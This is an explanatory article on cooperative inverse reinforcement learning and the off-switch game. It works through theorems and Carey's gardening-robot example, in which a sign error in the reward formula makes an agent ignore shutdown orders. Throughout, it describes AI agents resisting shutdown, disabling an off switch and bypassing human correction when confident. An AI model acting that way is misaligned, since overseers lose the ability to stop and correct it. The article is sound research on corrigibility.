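# When cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does not produce agents that accept correction

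## The CIRL game and what it means to accept correction

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of making a machine's objective match its users' actual objective.

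In most reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and the machine searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. A careless rule leads to behaviour that nobody wanted. For example, a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In CIRL, the machine starts out unsure of the final objective and learns about it from what the person does, rather than being given it by the designer.

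Such a machine might also be easier to correct, since a person who reaches for the off switch reveals something about what she wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that this benefit can disappear when the machine's model contains a mistake. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) listed uncertainty about reward among the remedies for machines that resist shutdown, but noted that researchers disagreed on whether it was a feature or a bug.

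### Learning a goal from behaviour

Planning starts from a reward function and produces actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from someone's actions and infers the reward function behind them, usually by assuming that the person picks the best available action, or nearly so. IRL alone isn't enough to make a good assistant. As Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP, a robot that infers the reward behind a person's morning routine and naively optimises it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. The person would rather have coffee waiting when she has finished washing. IRL also assumes that she behaves as though no robot were watching, so it doesn't account for actions she takes to teach the robot.

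CIRL addresses both problems by making the situation a game for two players, a human H and a robot R, where "robot" covers any AI agent. The game has these parts:

- a set of world states *s*;
- two sets of actions, one for H and one for R;
- a transition rule *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a parameterized reward function *r*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the formula that gives the reward once θ is known;
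- a prior *P*₀(*s*₀, θ), a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only H sees θ. At each step they observe the state, act, and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but R cannot observe it directly. A solution is a pair of policies, one per player, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and R's belief about θ, so R can discard the rest of the history.

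Later papers usually call CIRL games assistance games, and they let θ stand for almost anything. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding task where θ is the set of tests that the finished program should pass, and its experiments use an environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values of θ. However many values θ can have, R does not know θ but does have the formula that θ goes into, and the basic game assumes that this formula is correct.

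A simple example shows how R learns from H's actions. Suppose H wants either coffee or tea, and θ represents which. H moves first and takes down either the coffee grinder or the teapot. R then makes one of the two drinks, for a reward of 1 if it is the drink H wants and 0 if not. R starts with a probability of 70% for coffee and 30% for tea, and assumes that H reaches for the right object nine times in ten. If H takes down the teapot, R multiplies each starting probability by the chance that H would do so if she wanted that drink. This gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for tea and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for coffee. The probability of tea is now 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%, so R makes tea.

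Because H and R share the reward, H also has a reason to make her actions informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game about office supplies, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. H makes two items, and then R makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, H acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But R would take two staples as a sign that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, R makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on R's. A sensible H will therefore not always act as she would alone, even if R expects her to.

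### Beliefs, and errors that learning cannot repair

R's probabilities before it watches H are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. In the kitchen example, R's probability for tea rises from 30% to 79%. The support of a prior is the set of possibilities to which it gives more than zero probability. If R's prior covers only coffee and tea, cocoa lies outside the support. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the weight of the evidence, so cocoa's probability stays at zero and R will never conclude that H wants cocoa, even if H does.

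A Bayesian IRL agent updates its beliefs about θ in this way and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. It needs a prior over rewards and a model of how the human's behaviour depends on the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent version of the method, uses both. In the office-supply game, suppose R starts with a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1 and believes that H makes two staples only when θ is below 1/3. After H makes two staples, R's posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, and R acts as though θ were exactly 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75 and 50 of each are worth 50, so R makes staples.

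The model of the human usually allows for mistakes. A noisily rational human mostly chooses the best option but sometimes errs, and the rule for these errors varies between papers. Carey has R assume that H chooses at random with a probability below 1% and otherwise picks the best action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule under which worse mistakes are less likely.

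A bad prior may not matter much if R gets enough observations. Milli and colleagues rely on the standard statistical result that R's estimate converges on the true θ if the prior gives that value some weight and the rest of the model is right. But R may have to act before then. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns building one of two Tetris shapes. Suppose the robot initially assigns 30% probability to the shape the person wants. Her most informative block raises that only to about 46%, because it would also suit the other shape. The robot still considers the other shape more likely and places the last block accordingly. Its prior included the right shape, but no move available to her could have prevented the wrong result. Their robot interprets her moves as if she were working alone; one that expects her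 to be teaching can avoid this error.

Model misspecification is an error in R's assumptions that R cannot correct by learning. The missing cocoa is such an error in the prior. The reward formula can also be wrong. Suppose it has a term for the kind of drink but none for caffeine, and H drinks decaf after dinner. R can watch her for a year, become certain that she likes coffee, and still serve her regular coffee after dinner, because its formula treats regular and decaf as the same drink.

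Errors in the model of the human are harder to notice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If she keeps overlooking the cheap packet, observing more of her shopping trips will only make the robot more confident in that mistaken conclusion.

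Not every such error does harm. Freedman and colleagues simulated five classes of mistake about which options the human had, and the median loss was zero in each class, because the robot's belief often shifted too little to change what it did. In the worst class, though, some losses were an order of magnitude larger than the largest losses in two neighbouring classes, and a robot could come to believe the opposite of the truth. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, however, Skalse and Abate (2024) show mathematically that a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Neither paper is about shutdown, but they make it hard to treat a correct model as the normal case.

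### Correction and the shutdown button

An agent that accepts correction is usually called "corrigible". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word for an agent that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, the agent must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. They worry that ordinary goal-directed agents lack these properties by default. An agent that maximises some quantity will usually get more of it by continuing to run, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off, even if no one gave it a wish to survive.

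They then narrow the problem to a single button that tells the agent to stop. Carey takes four conditions from their treatment:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to create sub-agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.

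These conditions concern incentives, so a machine that obeys only because it is too weak to resist does not meet them. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could. They also showed why the second and third conditions are difficult to meet together. If shutdown gives the agent too little utility, it will accept a loss to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If shutdown gives it too much, it may misbehave on purpose so that they press it.

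The 2015 list has a fifth condition, that the agent should otherwise pursue its normal objective. Without it, a machine that never did anything would meet the conditions. Carey omits this condition from his list, but he judges each of his games by whether H has any strategy with a positive expected reward, which serves much the same purpose. Nayebi (2026) restates all five of the 2015 conditions as the definition of corrigibility.

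Soares and colleagues had also doubted that uncertainty about the objective would be enough to make an agent accept correction. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting that they can stop it by saying they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure what satisfies people, so it sets out to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. Complaints can change its choice of drug, but it still resists being turned off, because the programmers object to how it works out what is good, and it has no doubt about that. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) later reached a more hopeful result in *The Off-Switch Game*. They proved that a suitably uncertain R facing a rational H does best to defer by letting H decide whether its proposed action goes ahead.

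### Three meanings of good performance

Carey replied with a set of games in which an error in R's reward formula removes R's reason to obey a shutdown order. In its announcement post, *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was an assistant research fellow, described the work as being about cases where good performance in CIRL tasks does not imply that an agent will assist or cooperate with its programmers. "Good performance" can mean at least three things here, and an agent can have one without the others.

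It can mean that R is optimal by its own model, so that no other action has a higher expected reward given its prior, its formula and its assumptions about H. Every Bayesian IRL agent is optimal in this sense by construction, including the one whose model doesn't include cocoa.

Success in the CIRL game can mean high reward by H's true values, whatever R believes. When R's model is correct, acting optimally by that model is also the best R can do for H with the information it has. When the model is misspecified, this may no longer be true. But even high true reward can conflict with obedience. Milli and colleagues study this conflict in what they call a supervision POMDP, in which H recommends an action at each step and R decides whether to follow it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. An R that always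 follows H's recommendations can do no better than her own judgement, so it must sometimes disobey to earn more reward for her.

Accepting correction can also mean that R accurately predicts H's orders. This definition is attractive because an engineer can test it without knowing θ, by counting how often R's predictions match H's orders. Milli and colleagues use this idea to check for missing features. During a trial period, R obeys H while comparing its own choices with her orders. But R could predict an order accurately and still not follow it. If it predicts that H will say "stop", it could use that prediction to finish before she speaks.

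If R performs well in a CIRL game in one of these senses, does it follow that R will shut down when H tells it to, and not interfere with her means of telling it?

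## The off-switch game: why an uncertain agent lets itself be switched off

The main argument that CIRL produces agents that accept correction comes from the off-switch game, a one-round version of CIRL devised by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. R has an action in mind, and H has a switch that turns R off. R can bypass the switch, so H's control over R depends on R's incentives.

### Moves and payoffs

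R moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** R carries out the action at once, without giving H a chance to stop it. Disabling the switch is one way to do this.
- **Defer.** R tells H what it would like to do and waits. H then either presses the switch or lets R go ahead.
- **Switch off.** R turns itself off.

Let *U* be the utility that the action would bring H, on a scale where shutdown is worth 0. A positive *U* means that the action is better for H than turning R off. In CIRL terms, *U* plays the part of θ, so H knows it and R has only a belief about it. Both players receive the same payoff:

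| R's move | H would press the switch | H would let R go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *U* | *U* |
| Defer | 0 | *U* |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original paper. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking her is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is better than booking at once.

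### The incentive to defer

Let π(*U*) be the probability that H lets the action proceed when its utility is *U*. An R that defers receives *U* with that probability and 0 otherwise, so deferring is worth E[π(*U*)*U*], where E denotes the average over R's belief. If R doesn't ask, the best it can do is act when E[*U*] is positive and switch off when it is negative. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference:

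Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

R prefers to defer when Δ is positive and prefers one of the other moves when Δ is negative. The same quantity can also be written as the smaller of two terms:

Δ = min( −E[(1 − π(*U*))*U*], E[π(*U*)*U*] )

The term on the left compares deferring with acting. Their results differ only when H presses the switch, so the term depends only on the actions she would stop. The term on the right compares deferring with switching off, and their results differ only when H lets R go ahead. R therefore has a reason to defer if it expects the actions H stops to be bad on average and the actions she allows to be good on average. In particular, a refusal from H would have to convince R that its proposed action was bad.

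Theorem 1 covers a rational H, who lets the action proceed if *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. The left-hand term is the average harm she prevents. Neither term can be negative, because she stops only actions with negative *U* and allows only those with *U* of at least 0. Δ is the smaller of the two terms, so it is at least 0 and deferring is never a mistake. If R gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to its being negative, both terms are greater than 0 and deferring is better than any alternative.

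We can also see this by considering each value of *U* separately. Deferring to a rational H yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. Neither acting nor switching off ever yields more. This holds even if R's probabilities are inaccurate, and even if R is almost sure that the action is good.

So R has no reason to disable the switch or to press it itself, which were two of the conditions for accepting correction. Soares and colleagues had at best made an agent indifferent between these outcomes, whereas here R can have a positive reason to leave the decision to H.

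R's reason to wait for H depends on the connection between H's reply and *U*. Suppose lightning, rather than H, might turn R off, and R stays on with probability *p* whatever the value of *U*. Waiting is then worth *p*E[*U*], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. An R that expects its action to be good would protect itself from lightning while leaving H's switch alone.

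### Asking as a way to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. If information is free, and an agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility, the agent never expects to do worse by getting the information before it chooses. H's reply is information of this kind, because R learns from it whether *U* is positive or negative.

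Neth points out that the comparison is imperfect, because an agent that gathers information still makes the choice afterwards, while an R that defers hands the choice to H. This makes no difference if H is rational, since R would follow her answer anyway, but it matters if her answer might be wrong.

Suppose Rob now believes that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, again with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks. If she gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, asking is worth about 39.7, so Rob books without asking. He asks only if her error rate is below about 1.2%.

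At an error rate of 2%, a refusal would lower the probability that Alice likes the hotel from 90% to about 16%. Rob would still expect a gain of about 2.8 from booking, because the booking is worth 45 on average if she likes the hotel and −5 if she dislikes it. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, listening would be worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever she said. Rob therefore has a reason not to be bound by her answer, even though it has no objection to hearing it.

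### When H makes mistakes

An illustration with invented numbers shows how R's confidence and H's reliability work against each other. Suppose *U* is +4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Acting is worth 3 − 2 = 1. Deferring to a rational H is worth 3, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so Δ is 2. Now suppose H makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever kind of action R proposes. Deferring is then worth

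0.75 × 4 × (1 − *e*) − 0.25 × 8 × *e* = 3 − 5*e*

This is more than 1 only while *e* is below 0.4, so R can defer even to someone who is wrong more than a third of the time. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, acting is worth 3.88 and deferring is worth 3.96 − 4.04*e*, so R defers only while *e* is below about 2%. R would therefore defer to a person who errs 10% of the time in the original example but not in this one, although her judgement is the same in both.

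At the extreme, R is certain of *U*. The definition of Δ then gives π(*U*)*U* − max(*U*, 0). If *U* is positive, this equals −(1 − π(*U*))*U*, the loss when H stops a good action. If *U* is negative, it equals π(*U*)*U*, the loss when H allows a bad one. Neither can be above 0, and each equals 0 only if H is sure to make the right choice. This is Corollary 1: an R that is certain of a nonzero *U* finds deferring optimal only if H is rational, and even then R is merely indifferent. (The printed version of the formula appears to have its two cases the wrong way round.)

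An agent with a fixed reward function is certain in this sense, even if the function is wrong. It has nothing to learn from H's reply, so any chance that she will err gives it a reason not to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider some refusals to defer justified. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler couldn't tell whether the car was driving badly. But an overconfident R making the same calculation would also refuse to defer to a competent adult.

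### A formula for the trade-off

Theorem 2 turns this trade-off into a formula for the case where R's belief about *U* is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The paper applies it to a noisily rational H, who follows the rule

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

The number β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes rational, and as β grows very large her choice becomes a coin toss. If an action is worth β to her, she allows it about 73% of the time, and if it is worth 3β, about 95% of the time. She therefore makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. The theorem states that

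Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

The terms have the following meanings:

- σ² is the variance of R's belief, a measure of how unsure R is about *U*.
- π′(*U*) is the slope of H's rule, the rate at which her chance of allowing an action rises as the action gets better for her. Its average, E[π′(*U*)], measures how closely her decisions follow her interests.
- |μ| is the size of R's estimate of *U*, ignoring its sign. It is what R expects to lose if H overrules it for no good reason.
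- Pr(*C*) is the probability of a correction, meaning that H overrules R's best guess. If μ is positive, a correction is a press of the switch. If μ is negative, R's best guess is to switch off, and a correction is a decision to let the action proceed.

The product |μ| Pr(*C*) is what R would lose from corrections if they happened at random, as lightning strikes do, and the other product is what R gains because they are not random.

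The proof uses a property of Gaussian variables, that E[*U*π(*U*)] = μE[π(*U*)] + σ²E[π′(*U*)]. The left side is the value of deferring. If μ is positive, R's alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′(*U*)] − μ(1 − E[π(*U*)]), where 1 − E[π(*U*)] is Pr(*C*), the probability that H corrects R by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, R's alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. A correction now means that H lets the action proceed, so E[π(*U*)] is Pr(*C*) and the term μE[π(*U*)] equals −|μ| Pr(*C*).

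Deferring to H cannot be optimal for R if, on average, she is less likely to allow an action the better it is for her. If μ is 0, R has no preference between acting and switching off, so it always does best to ask a noisily rational H. For this H, the slope of π is π(*U*)(1 − π(*U*))/β. The slope is small if β is large, and also if R can predict her answer almost perfectly, because R learns little from an answer it can already predict.

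The formula also shows how weak the incentive can become. With a rational H and μ = 1, Δ falls from about 0.40 when σ is 2 to about 0.08 when σ is 1 and about 0.004 when σ is 0.5. Theorem 1 guarantees only that Δ is positive, and an incentive of 0.004 disappears if R expects H to make even occasional mistakes.

### How uncertain should a designer make R?

If uncertainty makes R defer, a designer might try to make R as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the drawbacks of doing this. In their model, a designer builds R for a customer she hasn't met. She knows how *U* varies across customers, and each customer gives R a noisy signal of that customer's *U*. The designer can keep R uncertain by making it treat the signal as less reliable than it is.

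R's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty. But the average value R produces is highest when its uncertainty matches the true posterior, the belief it would hold if it gave the signal the right weight. If R is more uncertain than that, it is ignoring useful information about what the customer wants. The average value falls faster when R has more actions to choose from, because it needs that information to decide which one to propose. "The Off-Switch Game" predicts that incentives for oversight will be harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

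A designer who cares only about performance should therefore give R accurate uncertainty and accept the resulting incentive to defer, which may be small if R has learned a great deal about H. A designer who wants a larger safety margin has to give up some performance. Both designers need to know the true posterior, but an error in R's model can keep them, as well as R, from knowing it.

### Human error without bell curves

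Theorem 2 assumes a Gaussian belief, but few real beliefs are exactly Gaussian. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) removed this restriction in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They also objected that game theory assumes rational players, while H in the original game is sometimes irrational. In their version, chance decides both *U* and H's utility function. H wants either what is good for her or the exact opposite, and she chooses rationally given that utility function.

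This is an odd picture of a person, but it simplifies the analysis. H has only two possible replies, so wanting the opposite of what is good for her some of the time has the same effect as making mistakes some of the time. R's best move then depends on five numbers:

- *p*, the probability that the action is good;
- *g*, the average benefit of a good action;
- *b*, the average harm of a bad one;
- *e*₁, the probability that H stops a good action;
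- *e*₂, the probability that H allows a bad one.

Acting is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*b*. Deferring is worth *p*(1 − *e*₁)*g* − (1 − *p*)*e*₂*b*. R prefers acting to deferring if

*pe*₁*g* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*₂)*b*

In words, R goes ahead without asking if the benefit it expects H to block is larger than the harm it expects her to prevent. (The formulas printed in the paper's theorem and corollary contain slips, and these versions follow from its proof.)

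H's two kinds of mistake affect R's choice differently, which a single error rate hides. In the earlier illustration, where *U* is +4 or −8, R prefers acting to deferring if 3*e*₁ > 2(1 − *e*₂). If H never allows bad actions, R will bypass her once she stops more than two-thirds of the good ones. If she sometimes allows bad actions but never stops good ones, R has no reason to bypass her, since it would have taken those bad actions anyway. R may therefore keep deferring to a supervisor who approves nearly everything, even though her supervision prevents little harm.

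The five numbers are enough only if, within the good actions and within the bad ones, H's chance of making a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues therefore claim too much when they present their result as covering any pattern of human error. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and H allows all of the 7s and half of the 1s. Good actions are worth 4 on average and she allows 75% of them, so the formula gives a value of 3 per good action, but the correct figure is 3.75. The formula therefore underestimates the value of deferring to a noisily rational H, who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake.

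### Learning from H before asking her

In the versions so far, R's belief about *U* is given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, criticise the 2017 model because its R never learns H's preferences and because its irrational human minimises her own utility. Because H has only two replies, the second assumption doesn't make the calculation wrong, but the missing learning is a real gap.

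In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here H first sends R a list of her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. R uses the list to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates H's utility for every option and how uncertain each estimate is. R then compares a new option with the status quo and can adopt the new option, do nothing or defer to H.

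Whenever H compares two options, she adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the utility of each (σ here describes H's errors, not R's belief). If the options differ in utility by *d*, she chooses the better one with probability Φ(*d*/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This noise affects both the list that R learns from and H's final decision. When H is noisier, R is less sure of what she wants, which is a reason to ask her, but her answer is also less reliable.

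The results have the same general form as before. If H is rational, R never does better by bypassing her. If H is noisy, R never defers when it has no uncertainty, and when it is uncertain, whether it defers depends on how uncertain it is and how noisy H is.

Benavoli and colleagues also simulated the game 1,000 times. In each run, R received 30 noisy choices and computed its belief by four different methods. One method kept only the single most probable utility function, as a standard neural network would, and R never deferred when using it. R treated its best guess as fact, even though a guess based on 30 noisy choices may be wrong. The other three methods kept some measure of uncertainty, and with them R made broadly similar decisions, which included deferring. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. However, they generated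 H's utilities from a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that R used, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when R uses the wrong kind of model.

Another model of H has her decline to choose when two options differ by less than she can perceive. An R that is certain of her utilities then has a reason to bypass her only in these close cases, because deferring is no worse in all others. R's willingness to defer therefore depends on the kind of mistakes it expects from H as well as their number. If H loses utility by sending messages, an R that is certain of her utilities will not defer even to a rational H, because asking her would incur that loss and tell R nothing new.

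A person can choose inconsistently without making a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person with two conflicting aims. If she must choose between options she cannot rank, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. If R assumes she has a single utility function, it will interpret the change as error, which weakens its reason to defer to her. The paper notes that the preference data used to train language models usually come from forced choices of this kind, and it proposes letting people answer that two options are not comparable.

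### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee in Theorem 1 depends on several assumptions:

- **H is rational and R is certain of it.** She knows *U*, and her answer always matches its sign.
- **H's answer is final.** R cannot hear the answer and then choose again.
- **Asking is free.** Neither the question nor the delay costs anything, and the question doesn't change what H wants.
- **H's answer is R's only source of information about *U*.** If there were others, R might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.
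- **There is one round, and R has no relevant private information.** In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an R that knows things H doesn't sometimes avoids shutdown even when H is perfectly rational.
- **R and H are concerned with the same *U*.** The quantity that R is trying to maximise is the one H consults when she decides.

Neth adds that R must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Some agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that work with ranges of probabilities, will turn down free information. Exact Bayesian updating also takes too much computation in many problems, so a realistic agent should not be certain that it will manage it. These concerns are serious if R makes its own choice after hearing H, but much less so if H is rational and her answer is final. Deferring is then at least as good as any alternative for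 every value of *U*, and a cautious agent can recognise that too.

The assumption that H never errs is much harder to drop. People misspeak, deceive themselves and sometimes lie. Neth shows that however small the chance of a misleading answer, R will refuse to defer if it is confident enough in its plan. Neth accepts that an R with a reasonable prior should refuse in such cases, just as the car should ignore the toddler. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers the task of specifying H's values correctly. If H can err, R's willingness to defer depends on its prior over those values, and a good prior is presumably as hard to specify as a good reward function. A single failure to defer can also have irreversible consequences, as in an example Neth borrows from Russell, where a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange.

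If H is rational, a poor prior does not cause this harm. But this protection requires R and H to be concerned with the same *U*, and an error in R's reward formula can violate that condition even if H never makes a mistake.

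## A sign error in the reward function: the agent ignores the order to shut down

The off-switch game uses a single quantity, *U*, both for what an action is worth to H and for what R tries to maximise. Carey built games in which the two can differ. In these games R can be unsure what H values, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every order she gives, and still carry on when she tells it to stop.

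### A formula that may be wrong

Carey started from the supervision POMDP of Milli and colleagues, in which R has the correct parameterized reward function and lacks only θ. Carey lets R's formula be wrong, and he adds button states, in which R can shut down. He calls the result a "supervision POMDP with imperfection". It has these parts:

- a set of world states, including a starting state;
- a set of terminal states, which end the game and include an off state;
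- a set of button states, the non-terminal states in which the shutdown action is available;
- a set Θ of reward parameters;
- a set of actions, including the shutdown action, which leads to the off state;
- H's parameterized reward function, which fixes the true reward;
- a transition rule;
- a distribution *P*₀ over pairs, each made up of a value of θ and a reward formula for R.

Chance first draws θ and R's formula from *P*₀. At each step, H sees the state and recommends an action, and R can then take any action available in that state. H can recommend shutdown only in a button state. The game ends when it reaches a terminal state.

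In the two games below, an order to shut down is only a recommendation. This differs from the off-switch game, where H's answer was final once R had deferred. Here R hears the answer and then makes its own choice. (Carey's later games enforce the order.)

R is a Bayesian IRL agent that expects H to recommend the best action, except with a probability ε, below 0.01, that she chooses at random. R uses its own reward formula to judge which action is best, so an error in the formula also changes how R interprets her orders. Carey specifies that R has the correct prior over θ but does not know that its formula may be wrong.

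### A game without a button

In the first game, R's only choice that matters is between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For example, R might be a gardening robot that can either pull up weeds or spray them. Spraying works better but kills bees, and θ is 1 if H cares about bees.

R has the correct formula 90% of the time. In the other 10%, a plus sign has replaced the minus sign, and R believes that spraying is worth 2 + 52θ.

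| | H doesn't care about bees (θ = 0) | H cares about bees (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weeding by hand | 1 | 1 |
| Spraying, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Spraying, by the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

An R with the correct formula follows H's orders. Before it hears from her, it expects spraying to be worth −24 on average, so it would weed by hand. Suppose ε is 0.01, the top of Carey's range. H then gives the wrong order 0.5% of the time, because half of her random choices are right. If she orders R to spray, the probability that she cares about bees falls from 50% to 0.5%. Spraying is then worth 2 − 52 × 0.005 = 1.74, which is more than the 1 that weeding by hand is worth, so R sprays. If she orders it to weed by hand, that probability rises to 99.5%, spraying is worth about −50, and R weeds by hand.

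An R with the faulty formula sprays whatever H orders. It expects spraying to bring at least 2 for either value of θ, while weeding by hand brings only 1, so no belief about θ could change its choice. H's orders don't change its belief either. Because the faulty formula makes spraying best whether or not H cares about bees, R takes an order to weed by hand to be a slip, which is equally likely for both values of θ. R's probability that H cares about bees stays at 50%, and it expects 28 from spraying.

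H's best policy is to give honest orders, since a correct R follows them and a faulty R ignores whatever she says. The expected reward is then:

| R's formula | θ | Probability | What R does | Reward to H | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Sprays | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Weeds by hand | 1 | 0.45 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | Sprays | 2 | 0.10 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | Sprays | −50 | −2.50 |

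The total is −1.05, so no policy gives H a positive expected reward and the game fails Carey's test. Carey doesn't calculate this figure, because a rougher argument shows that the value is negative. The last row subtracts 2.5 from the total, and no outcome is worth more than 2. If R's formula were always correct, the game would be worth 1.5. As it is, H would do better not to use the robot, which would be worth 0.

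### Adding the order to shut down

In the second game, R passes through a button state after it chooses the risky path but before it does any damage. In the garden, this is when the robot has filled its sprayer but hasn't yet sprayed anything. H can then recommend shutdown, which is worth 0.

An R with the correct formula obeys the order to shut down, even when it contradicts an earlier order. Suppose H cares about bees but orders R to spray by mistake, and then tells it to shut down. R knows that one of the two orders was a mistake. Shutdown is only one of the three actions available in the button state, so a random choice there would usually produce a different order. R calculates a probability of about 60% that H cares about bees. Spraying is then worth about −29, so R shuts down.

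Now suppose that R has the faulty formula and H cares about bees. She orders R to weed by hand, but it fills the sprayer. A correct R would have obeyed, so she can tell that R is faulty, and she orders it to shut down. By R's formula, shutting down is worse than spraying for either value of θ, so R treats this order as another slip and its belief again stays at 50%. It expects 28 from spraying and 0 from shutting down, so it sprays.

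The value of the game is still −1.05. H doesn't need the shutdown order when R is correct, because weeding by hand is worth 1 and shutdown is worth 0. She needs it when R is faulty, but then R ignores it. If the faulty R obeyed, the loss of 50 would become 0 and the value of the game would rise by 2.5.

With the faulty R, the agent therefore has no incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, which violates the first of the four conditions that Carey took from Soares and colleagues.

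### Which premise of the earlier theorems fails

Carey traces the failure to an assumption behind the earlier results, that R has the correct posterior over θ. Milli and colleagues proved that under this assumption, R never lowers H's expected reward by departing from her orders. The first theorem in "The Off-Switch Game" is a similar but more specific result. The faulty R violates the assumption. After an order to weed by hand, it should raise the probability that H cares about bees to at least 99.5%, but it leaves it at 50%. An R that followed the orders of a rational H would earn her 1.5 on average, while the faulty R earns her −24.

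The diagnosis is correct but incomplete, because the right posterior over θ would not help this agent. Suppose someone convinced R that H cares about bees. R would then be right about θ, but it would expect 54 from spraying instead of 28. To have a correct belief about the reward, R needs the right formula as well as the right θ.

The faulty R also has plenty of uncertainty. It considers 2 and 54 equally likely values for spraying, which gives a standard deviation of 26. But both values are positive, so it assigns no probability to shutting down being better. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues guarantees a positive incentive to defer only when R thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

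More data would not correct the error. Suppose θ stays the same and H orders R to weed by hand on 1,000 days in a row. With ε at 0.01, R expected about five such orders, whatever the value of θ. A human observer would conclude that something was wrong with R's model. R would remain at 50%, because Bayes' rule only compares the possibilities R has been given. All of them make the orders equally surprising, and they don't include the possibility that the formula has the wrong sign. R also never observes the reward, so it can't learn from the dead bees.

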